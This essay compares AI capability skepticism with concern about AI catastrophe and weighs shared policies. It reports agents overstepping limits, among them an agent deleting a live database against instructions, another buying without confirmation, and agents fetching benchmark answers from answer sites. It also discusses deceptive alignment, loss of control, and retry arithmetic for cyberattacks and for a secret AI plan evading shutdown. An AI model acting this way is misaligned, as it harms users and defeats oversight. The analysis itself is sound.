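# Do Skepticism About AI Capabilities and Concern About AI Catastrophe Recommend the Same Policies?

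## What are the two worries, and who holds them?

Calls to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) come from people who disagree about what AI can do. Capability skeptics think that AI systems are less competent or less dependable than their makers claim, and that the main danger is relying on them too much. People concerned about catastrophic risk (the "catastrophe-concerned") think that AI may become capable enough to cause mass harm, because someone misuses it or because people can no longer control it. Both groups ask governments for audits, limits on AI, human oversight and liability. They can use the same words for different demands, partly because each worry combines several claims, and people who accept one of those claims often reject another.

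### Three kinds of skepticism

A skeptic may think that present systems are brittle, meaning that they do well in tests but tend to fail when conditions change slightly, and that people overtrust them, or rely on them more than their performance justifies. A skeptic may instead think that future systems will reach a limit in what they can do, or that AI will change society slowly even if its capabilities keep rising.

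The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a good example of brittleness in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and swamped physicians with false alerts. Its training data included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which a hospital does not yet know when it needs a warning. A case like this fairly clearly supports testing the tool where people will use it, keeping it out of decisions it gets wrong, making sure someone can catch its errors, and holding someone liable for the errors that get through. None of these policies depends on what AI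 will be able to do in ten years.

The ceiling claim, by contrast, is a reason for fewer rules on advanced AI. If today's methods are near their limit, rules written for far stronger successors impose costs and protect nobody. Yann LeCun, who for years led AI research at Meta, has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. He also puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, as Field noted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

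It has also become less plausible over time. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that models could barely write one sensible line of code four years earlier, and that they now wrote most of the code at the big AI developers. Amodei's company sells such models, but Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who built their reputations on debunking inflated claims, also write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly.

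Narayanan and Kapoor are the best-known defenders of the slow-effects claim. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say they expect gradual impacts "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people adopt the products, and organizations slowly rebuild their work around them. Each step can go only so fast. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos did little for productivity, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but that use covered between 0.5 and 3.5 percent of work hours. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments have time, and they should act where people use AI. Governments should also remove obstacles to useful AI, though a person worried only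 about brittleness might prefer to keep some of them.

The brittleness claim and the slow-effects claim are in tension. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute slow adoption in medicine and criminal justice partly to institutions' reluctance to hand serious decisions to tools they cannot vouch for. The more cautious institutions are, the less reason there is to worry about overtrust. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest users set the pace, not the most careful ones, and cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. The two figures measure different things, and neither shows how many doctors accepted a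 wrong answer. Still, if the higher figure is closer to the truth, professionals adopted unreliable tools without waiting for their institutions, which would mean that AI is spreading faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think and that brittleness matters more.

Only one of the three claims, that AI is brittle, gives a reason to regulate AI because it performs badly. The comparison with concern about catastrophic risk therefore depends mainly on that claim. The other two matter where they affect how much time governments have or whether stronger systems are worth preparing for.

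### Three kinds of catastrophe

People concerned about catastrophe also have several dangers in mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists misuse of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, as well as loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Runaway automation of AI research is a further danger, and it could bring both about sooner.

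Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and a system that works. Skeptics and people worried about catastrophe disagree mostly about where to put the defenses against it. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of phishing, or sending deceptive emails to steal passwords. A model asked to draft a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for a marketer or a thief, so they would rely on email filters, browser protections and user training, and expect little from safeguards inside the model. Amodei emphasizes the developer's role more. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether anyone can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them.

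Loss of control does not require anyone to intend harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) sets out the usual argument. As systems become more capable, they get better at taking long sequences of actions toward distant goals without supervision. Training may give them goals that their developers did not intend. Since more resources help with almost any goal, such a system would tend to gather them and could end up in conflict with people. Researchers have seen harmless cases of training producing unintended goals. One program, trained to win points in a boat-racing game, learned to circle the same targets endlessly instead of finishing the race.

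Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite lesson from the boat-racing case. They argue that in open-ended settings, such agents will be more ineffective than dangerous. A robot that fetched paperclips "as quickly as possible" by ignoring traffic laws would be withdrawn long before anyone let it run a factory. The reply is that a capable enough system might behave well while people are testing it and badly once it has power, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and expect AI itself to help defenders with it. Much of the dispute is over whether good behavior in small jobs is evidence of good behavior in large ones. It is for most machines, but it is weaker evidence for a system that can tell when it is being tested.

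In runaway automation of AI research, called recursive self-improvement, AI does the work of building better AI, which then does that work faster. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that developers might soon build a system "smart enough to develop its own successor". The harm from this loop would be indirect, because it would leave people less time to notice and fix everything else. The loop would also run inside a company, on models it had not yet sold. A law that governs only how customers use AI would therefore not cover it, though the same law might do a good deal about a sepsis tool.

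### *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology"

The two forecasts that have come to represent the debate differ mainly on recursive self-improvement. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and their co-authors released in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, within a few years. In their 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project team expected recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years. They also expected AI to spread fast, conceding only that some people would hold out and that industrial uses, which may need robots and refitted factories, face more barriers. They think such delays would not matter much, because the important adopters are AI companies, the government and the military, and because a superintelligent system could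 help its owners get around obstacles that slow others down, including regulation. Their argument does not require a sudden jump in capabilities, since they think progress could be continuous and still dangerously steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

"AI as Normal Technology" came out two weeks later. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI, like electricity or the internet, is transformative but still a tool that people can and should keep under control. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think society can keep very capable systems from acquiring much power. They call superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, incoherent. In their view, the main limits on AI lie outside the system, in institutions and in the need to try things out in the real world, so faster research and better technical design would not remove them.

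They concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their whole thesis is more likely to fail if recursive self-improvement arrives. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan called the framework correct "unless/until there's a discontinuity" and explained why he was not very worried about recursive self-improvement. By November he, Kapoor and Bommasani had made measuring progress toward it the first item on the agenda of their new research organization. So the two teams, who have also written a joint statement of what they agree on, now watch for some of the same signs, though they still disagree about what would happen next.

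*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down the arguments of opposing experts, traces the dispute over extinction to different predictions and claims about cause and effect, not to different ideas of a good outcome. Evidence might therefore settle the dispute, though perhaps not before governments have to choose policies.

### Who stands where

Commentators usually divide the debate into three camps. Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, uses a scheme from the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain: accelerationists, who want AI built fast with little oversight; "safetyists", who fear catastrophe; and skeptics. Tran counts Narayanan and Kapoor as skeptics. They object to the label and say that only someone inside the Silicon Valley bubble could think it fits. They have a point, since they reject the ceiling claim and call themselves enthusiastic early adopters. But they are among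 the most careful critics on brittleness and overtrust, and on those issues they belong with the skeptics.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is a skeptic about AI capabilities who shares much of the concern about catastrophe. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable. Yet in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) accused the leading laboratories of doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" with no serious plan for the risks. In the same piece he played down extinction, arguing that humans are too widespread and resilient. Moriarty (2026), in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, reports that Marcus predicted loss of life and called self-regulation insufficient.

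The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru are hardly worried about AI catastrophe. In 2021 they and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that language models produce fluent text without understanding and that readers supply the missing meaning. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later coined the acronym TESCREAL to criticize a set of futurist ideas. According to the magazine Prospect, these ideas underlie both the fear of AI doom and the enthusiasm for building AI faster. Some like-minded critics also suspect that talk of catastrophe serves as advertising.

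Laboratory leaders fit awkwardly among those concerned about catastrophe, because they are building what they warn about. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower capability gains, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but objected to letting the winning company set the pace. Safety researchers and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, have less to gain commercially. They also don't think today's systems are dependable. The AI Futures Project's reply, for example, opens with a chatbot that declared itself "MechaHitler", briefly went offline, and returned to users who still treated it as an oracle. The project offers the episode as proof of fast adoption, but it is equally good evidence that users trust these systems too much.

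Ordinary researchers combine the two worries too. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 27 percent thought existing methods could produce AI better at science than the best human scientists, while 77 percent said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least half of them endorsed that concern without thinking existing methods could produce such AI. Only about a tenth of those Field invited replied, and the answers date from before much of the recent progress, so the percentages deserve little weight. Still, it is evidently common to doubt current methods and also be concerned about catastrophe.

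Some people hold neither worry. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen put "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" on a list of ideas that he considers a campaign against technology, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Data & AI Ethics*. A forum essay, *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public*, describes a thought experiment in which everyone is asked whether over-regulation threatens humanity more than under-regulation does. Its guess is that Andreessen and LeCun would say yes, while Gebru and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic of the people worried about catastrophe, would say no. That guess seems right, and it means that two people can disagree completely about what AI is and still want it regulated.

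Skeptics also overlap with advocates of "AI ethics", a community that studies bias, privacy, surveillance, labor and concentrated power. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) describe an "apparent conflict" between this community, which focuses on immediate harms, and people who worry about powerful future systems. Many ethics advocates are skeptics, because a biased hiring tool often also works badly. But their objections don't depend on AI failing, since face recognition becomes a greater threat to privacy as it gets more accurate. A skeptic, by contrast, may care only about whether the product works. Even people who agree that AI is not about to become superintelligent don't all share one position. In a November 2026 talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, the critic Audrey Watters rejected the word "normal" itself.

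### Four instruments

An audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against a standard, either before release or at intervals afterwards. Limits come in two forms. A use limit restricts what people may use a system for or allow it to decide. A release limit restricts whether, when or to whom a developer may make a model available, or how fast it may develop more capable ones.

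Human oversight means that people can watch, correct or stop a system while it works. It can mean that a person approves every decision, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an extreme form that often turns into rubber-stamping. It can also mean monitoring that brings a person in when the system behaves unexpectedly. Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, which is supposed to make companies careful beforehand.

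## Can the same AI system be both unreliable and dangerous?

An AI system that fails too often to run a customer service desk may still be able to take over a company's computer network. Evidence that a system is unreliable therefore doesn't necessarily show that it is safe, and governments may not have to choose between the two worries. Researchers have tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for both reliability and danger. On general assistant tasks, it often succeeded on one run and failed on the next. On a simulated corporate network, it carried out a complete attack in 3 of 10 attempts. That success rate would be too low for most jobs, but it may be high enough for an attacker.

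### How reliable agents are

An agent is an AI system that acts on a user's behalf, for example by running code or changing a booking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton University distinguished an agent's accuracy (how often it succeeds) from its reliability (how consistently and predictably it performs). They circulated a first version in February 2026 and later extended the study to cover 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

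The team tested agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's service desk, where the agent talks to customers, issues refunds and changes bookings. The team used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed the format of dates and data, and asked each agent how confident it was. A language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules. The team used the results to calculate twelve metrics in four groups.

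| Group | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end the same way, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, when data formats change and when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
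| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm it does when it breaks one |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The team reports safety separately, because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent would still get a good average score.

The most important metric for comparing the two worries is outcome consistency. An agent's score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds, and its overall score is the average over all tasks. Five successes in five runs score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. In February, *New Paper*, a summary for general readers by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, gave a range of 0.30 to 0.75. This was too low because the original formula gave zero to any task on which the five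 runs did not all agree. Several readers spotted the mistake, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now gives a range of 0.55 to 0.87.

The main finding still holds after the correction. Accuracy ranges from 17 percent for the weakest agent to 80 percent for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The newer models are clearly more accurate than their predecessors, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable than the model before it. Agents handle server failures well but still have trouble when someone rephrases a request. Their stated confidence has become more accurate on average, but on GAIA they have not become better at predicting which tasks they will get wrong. Small models are often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways to approach a task. Consistency also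 depends heavily on the type of task, and Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists the model's consistency as 0.84 on airline tasks and 0.61 on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues' phrase "small improvements" may understate the change. The best agent falls 0.13 short of a perfect reliability score, less than half the worst agent's shortfall of 0.31. The team notes that a straight line through their February data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect progress to follow that line because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the one before. They also think an agent working alone on something important would need to be right 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time before the pattern of its errors stopped mattering, so the pattern still matters for an agent that is right only 80 percent of the time.

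The team tested agents on two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and used only one software setup for each. The newest models in the study are also older than the models that are now best at hacking.

### What the models can do at their best

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models can attack simulated networks without help. GPT-5.5 succeeded in three out of ten attempts on a small, undefended network to which it already had initial access. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in six out of ten attempts on the same network, and in three out of ten on a second network that no model had beaten before.

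The institute's December 2026 test was much harder. Specialists had reviewed the security design of the simulated company network, and nobody had planted a way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The conditions favored the models, however. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

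The security company Irregular found clearer limits. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded at every simulated network attack but scored only 52 percent at evading detection, hardly better than its predecessor. The model also did not get into fully hardened targets.

Still, models have come to succeed at hacking more dependably as well as more often. The institute estimates the length, in hours of expert work, of the longest cyber task that models complete 80 percent of the time. That length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. This is consistent with the Princeton results, because an 80 percent success rate across many tasks doesn't show whether the agent fails the same ones each time. But a skeptic who has watched an agent botch refunds should not assume it will fail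 as often at hacking.

Forecasting is another skill on which skeptics can check their expectations. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple software tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explained that forecasting is unlike chess, where a computer can win by calculating more. They think expert teams already extract nearly everything useful from the available information.

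By mid-2026, human experts had almost lost their lead over AI in forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described a season of the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, in which people took the top two places and an AI came third. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had likely matched people with exceptional forecasting records. In September, AFP reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Cup. Ben Wilson of Metaculus then compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals, as a team, led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

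The prediction has held if taken literally, since a tie with a team of professionals is not outperformance. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a tie if the experts were already near the limit of how well the task can be done. But a tie could also come just before AI pulls ahead, so the next few rounds matter more than this one.

A forecaster can also average many runs of an inconsistent model and still get a good forecast, because some of the errors cancel, whereas an airline can't average five decisions about one refund.

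### Twenty steps and twenty tries

Suppose a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time. If any mistake ruins the job, the chance of finishing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of finishing, the agent would have to get each step right about 99.95 percent of the time. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) criticizes benchmarks made up of short tasks because in longer work, errors accumulate and the agent has more half-finished material to corrupt.

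Now suppose an attacker's model breaks into a network on 30 percent of tries, and the attacker can try 20 times without penalty. The chance that every try fails is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08 percent, so the attacker gets in 99.9 percent of the time. Unlike the company with the 20-step job, which needs every step to go right, the attacker needs only one success and can discard the failures.

Both figures assume independence, meaning that a failure at one step or try does not change the odds at the next. Real failures often share a cause. That helps the company, because when errors cluster in a few jobs, more of the other jobs finish without errors. But it hurts an attacker who keeps trying the same network. If "30 percent" means that the model always breaks into three networks in ten and never into the other seven, 20 tries against one of those seven will all fail.

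Outcome consistency distinguishes a model with a 30 percent chance against every network, which scores 0.16, from one that always beats three of ten networks and never beats the other seven, which scores a perfect 1. The same inconsistency that makes an agent useless to an airline therefore gives an attacker reason to try again. The institute's spring results look more like the inconsistent case, since the same model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others against the same network.

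An agent can also retry within a single run. If the agent with the 20-step job notices each mistake and can retry that step once, its chance per step rises to 99.75 percent and its chance of finishing to 95 percent. Retrying works well in hacking, because an agent can usually tell whether it has got in. This may partly explain why GPT-6.2 Astra could be so dependable over attacks that took hours. Retrying also works well in the search for a mathematical proof, if a computer can check each attempt. But an agent that issues a wrong refund may not find out until the customer complains.

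### When another try costs something

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the attacker can retry without consequences. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 20 percent chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good. The chance of ever getting in falls from near certainty to about 68 percent. If each failure has a 50 percent chance of exposing the attacker, it falls to 46 percent. Irregular's evasion score suggests that detection would be a serious obstacle on a monitored network, but it can't be used directly in this calculation because it isn't a detection rate per attempt. However, an attacker who doesn't care which company to rob can move on to another and start again. Defenders can also make repeated attempts on their own systems to find flaws first, which matters a great deal for decisions about releasing models.

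Retries also cost money. Bowley, in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, calculated that a model with three successes in ten would need three or four runs per success, costing roughly $2,900 to $3,500 in total. A human expert could do the same job in 14 hours for $1,750 to $2,625. That was a fair objection in the spring, but by December the AI Security Institute put the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run at $168. At that price, even a 30 percent success rate would mean a cost of about $560 per success. More computing power also raises the success rate, though with diminishing returns. In earlier tests, the institute found that each doubling of the computing budget raised the rate by about the same amount.

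Some failures prevent a second attempt. A person who bungles a biological attack may be arrested or injured before making another. The same is true in some loss-of-control scenarios. If an AI system had to carry out a long secret plan, and its operators would shut it down at the first slip, the 36 percent calculation would apply to it. This gives skeptics some reason for reassurance, but less if the operators mistake the slip for an ordinary malfunction and restart the system, as they naturally might with software that malfunctions all the time.

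### Damage without an attacker

An agent can also be skilled enough to do damage but poor at judging what its user wants. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite being told not to. They also cite OpenAI's Operator, an agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both incidents were failures of reliability, but a less capable agent would not have reached the database or the checkout.

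The Princeton team saw a milder version of this in its own tests. In many cases, an agent working on GAIA went straight to a website that hosted the answers, which took some competence but which nobody had asked it to do. The team had to block such sites and remove an answer file that the agents could have opened.

Skill does seem to make such lapses rarer. On τ-bench, the most recent models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most violations were minor or moderate, with wrong charges and refunds the most common. But the expected harm is the chance of a violation multiplied by its severity, and people give better agents more to do. In an invented example, if the chance of a violation fell from 10 percent to 2 percent while the typical damage rose from $100 to $10,000, the expected loss per task would rise from $10 to $200. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the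 same pattern of risk in agents, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic.

Ordinary use also gives rare failures many chances to occur, without an attacker having to make repeated attempts. An agent with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disastrous act on each task has a 63 percent chance of committing at least one in 1,000 tasks, and companies run popular agents on far more tasks than that.

Perfect consistency would not remove the danger either, because an agent could consistently do the wrong thing. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated and still pursue goals its user does not share.

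### What each premise requires of policy

If AI is unreliable, anyone who deploys an agent needs to know how it performs on repeated runs in the conditions where it will be used, and needs a rule for what performance is good enough. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot project, with stricter requirements for agents that do more on their own. They would not let an agent act unsupervised if it succeeds 90 percent of the time but fails unpredictably, though it may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work. Researchers at CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, have since used the study to advise NIST, the US standards agency.

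If AI is dangerous, governments need to know the most a model can do with its safeguards off and a large budget, and they need some control over who can use that ability. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. The definition doesn't specify a success rate. The arithmetic is also a reason to make retries harder, for example by watching accounts for repeated attempts and detecting intruders early. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their ability to withstand and recover from attacks.

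Agents can do damage by mistake, which is a reason to give every agent narrow permissions, keep backups, and require a person's approval before anything irreversible. These precautions don't depend on knowing whether the next failure will come from incompetence, a bad instruction or a goal that nobody intended.

The two premises support different answers about whether to make agents more reliable. A hospital or an airline would measure an agent's reliability in order to improve it. But a more consistent agent is also more useful to an attacker who gets only one try. Rabanser and colleagues also expect reliability testing to speed up the development of more capable models, which they see as a benefit but someone who wants capabilities to grow more slowly would see as a drawback.

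## How can people who disagree about the facts support the same policy?

People who fear different failures can support the same rule without settling who is right. For example, backups protect a database whether an AI agent deletes it by mistake or in pursuit of a goal nobody gave it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of consensus an incompletely theorized agreement.

### Agreement without a shared theory

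Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gave the example of a law that protects endangered species. One supporter may believe people have duties to nature, another may think rare species keep ecosystems stable, and a third may hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. A court can apply the law without choosing among these reasons.

People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Nearly everyone thinks murder is wrong, but they disagree about abortion. American legislators have created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what those words meant. Sunstein was more interested in agreement on particular outcomes, because judges have to decide cases together whatever they think about justice in general. One of his examples is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members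 had to write guidelines for punishing crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by severity, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that best deterred crime, but nobody had data linking small changes in a sentence to the number of crimes. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average sentences that judges had imposed.

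Such agreements save time and make defeat easier to bear. People who lose a case lose only that case, since nobody has declared their whole outlook mistaken. But Sunstein also warned that agreement doesn't guarantee a good result. A rule that nobody under twenty may work would be clear to everyone but still bad. The Sentencing Commission may have carried the prejudices of earlier judges into its guidelines.

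Sunstein wrote mainly about people who disagree over values, whereas skeptics and the catastrophe-concerned disagree mostly about facts. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argued that the idea can also work for factual disputes if the dispute looks unlikely to end soon and some practical problem is urgent. They had in mind AI scholars who focus on near-term problems and those who focus on long-term ones, a division that only partly matches the one between skeptics and the catastrophe-concerned. They suggested four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and technologies that let authorities shape what people believe. For example, someone worried about fraud and someone worried about far more advanced AI could both want researchers to consider misuse before they publish.

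Stix and Maas named three weaknesses of such agreements. An agreement may be brittle, because people who never discussed their reasons don't know when they will stop agreeing. This risk is greater when they disagree about facts, because new evidence can change one side's mind but not the other's. An agreement may also end a useful argument too early, so that two groups settle on one policy when further discussion would have led both to prefer another. Finally, it may be too vague to matter. A promise of "responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, unlike a certification scheme with named safety tests.

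Researchers who study AI safety and AI ethics seldom attempt agreements of this kind. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, had a language model rate 3,536 papers on how far they engaged with the other field and combined its ideas with their own. The model classified 95.4 percent as disengaged and only 59 papers as serious attempts to connect the two. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship collaborations stayed within one field. This separation need not mean hostility, since a paper about a statistical measure of fairness may have no reason to discuss human extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both fields worry about transparency and weak governance, and they recommend working on these shared problems without trying to merge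 the communities or their worldviews.

### Robustness and the four relations

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers should prefer robust policies, which stay helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. The AI Futures Project made a related request from the other side in October 2025, when Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo called for "concrete stress-testing" of AI policy proposals.

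A low-regret policy, which helps or does little harm whichever view of AI's future proves right, passes the robustness test. Doing nothing also passes if "harmless" means no worse than the present. The test is therefore better at ruling out risky policies than at finding good ones. Finding good ones requires looking separately at how a policy affects each worry. There are four main possibilities.

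| Relation between the worries | Example |
|---|---|
| Same rule for both reasons | Developers must report serious AI incidents |
| Same name but different content | "Audits" that check for dependable performance, or for dangerous abilities |
| Helps one and leaves the other unaffected | Testing a sepsis tool in the hospitals that will use it |
| Helps one and harms the other | Banning open-weight models, if openness makes society safer in one future and more exposed in another |

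Whether people who disagree about the facts support the same policy depends on its details, so they can easily mistake a shared name for a shared rule. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, distinguished agreement on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", from agreement on particular practices. Abstract phrases make constitutions possible, but a company that must undergo an "audit" needs to know who will examine which system, when, and what happens if the system fails. Writing out those details may reveal that two groups want different things, or that one examiner could do what both want.

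Measures that help only one side are useful for bargaining. A legislature could pass one law that includes hospital testing for the skeptics and, for those worried about catastrophe, research on verifying AI agreements modeled on arms control. Neither group would have to accept the other's reasons. But money and attention are limited, so such measures usually affect the other side at least a little. Roytburg and Miller report a common complaint that work on unlikely catastrophes takes talent and funding away from work on harms that people already suffer.

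### A worked example

Suppose there are only two possible worlds. In the normal world, AI remains a tool under human control, and most harm comes from errors, people trusting AI too much, and companies having too much power. In the dangerous world, AI becomes capable enough to cause mass harm. The values below are invented, and zero is the value of adopting no new policy.

| Policy | Normal world | Dangerous world |
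|---|---|---|
| Require incident reporting | +2 | +3 |
| Ban open-weight models | −4 | +6 |
| Promote open release | +3 | −8 |

Let *p* be the probability that someone assigns to the dangerous world. The expected value of incident reporting is 2(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, or 2 + *p*. The same calculation gives −4 + 10*p* for the ban and 3 − 11*p* for promoting open release. Reporting beats promotion when *p* is above 1/12, about 8 percent, and it beats the ban when *p* is below 2/3, about 67 percent. If a government can choose only one of the three, reporting is the best choice for anyone whose *p* is between those figures, even though it isn't the best policy in either world.

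For example, someone who thinks the dangerous world is 20 percent likely values reporting at 2.2, promotion at 0.8 and the ban at −2. Someone who thinks it is 50 percent likely values reporting at 2.5, promotion at −2.5 and the ban at 1. Both choose reporting, even though they disagree a good deal about the future.

They agree only on reporting once the government can adopt more than one policy. Reporting helps at every value of *p*, so both would keep it. But promotion is better than nothing only when *p* is below 3/11, about 27 percent, and the ban is better than nothing only above 40 percent. If the effects simply add up, the person at 20 percent wants reporting and promotion, worth 3.0 together, while the person at 50 percent wants reporting and the ban, worth 3.5. Only people between 27 and 40 percent would want reporting alone. Two groups can therefore look more united than they are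 when a legislature has time for only one policy.

The effects may not simply add up, because incident reports could help a government decide about open weights. Someone who puts the chance of the dangerous world at 35 percent would leave open weights alone. But if reports could show for certain which world was coming before the government had to decide, the government would promote open release in the normal world and ban it in the dangerous one. On average that would be worth 0.65 × 3 + 0.35 × 6, or about 4, on top of the value of reporting itself. Real reports would be much less conclusive, and waiting has drawbacks, but the potential gain is still a good reason to treat evidence gathering as a goal in its own right, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

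The table also helps explain why they think compromise between the two worldviews is "unlikely to work". If the effects of a policy halfway between the ban and promotion were the average of theirs, it would be worth −0.5 in the normal world and −1 in the dangerous one, which is worse than doing nothing in both. Real compromises can do better than the average, for instance by treating the most capable models differently from the rest.

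The two people in the example agree on every number except *p*, but people who agree about how likely danger is can still disagree about what would reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably dispute the +6 as well. They argue that nonproliferation, or limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, leaves society dependent on a few companies and unprepared if a model leaks, so it might make a catastrophe more likely. If the ban were worth −1 in the dangerous world, no value of *p* could justify it.

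### The 2025 joint statement

The best evidence that the two camps can agree in writing is a joint statement by people behind their best-known forecasts. In July 2025, at a two-day workshop held by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a statement, and Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors revised it until it represented all of their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The first five of its 11 points are mostly forecasts, and the other six concern policy.

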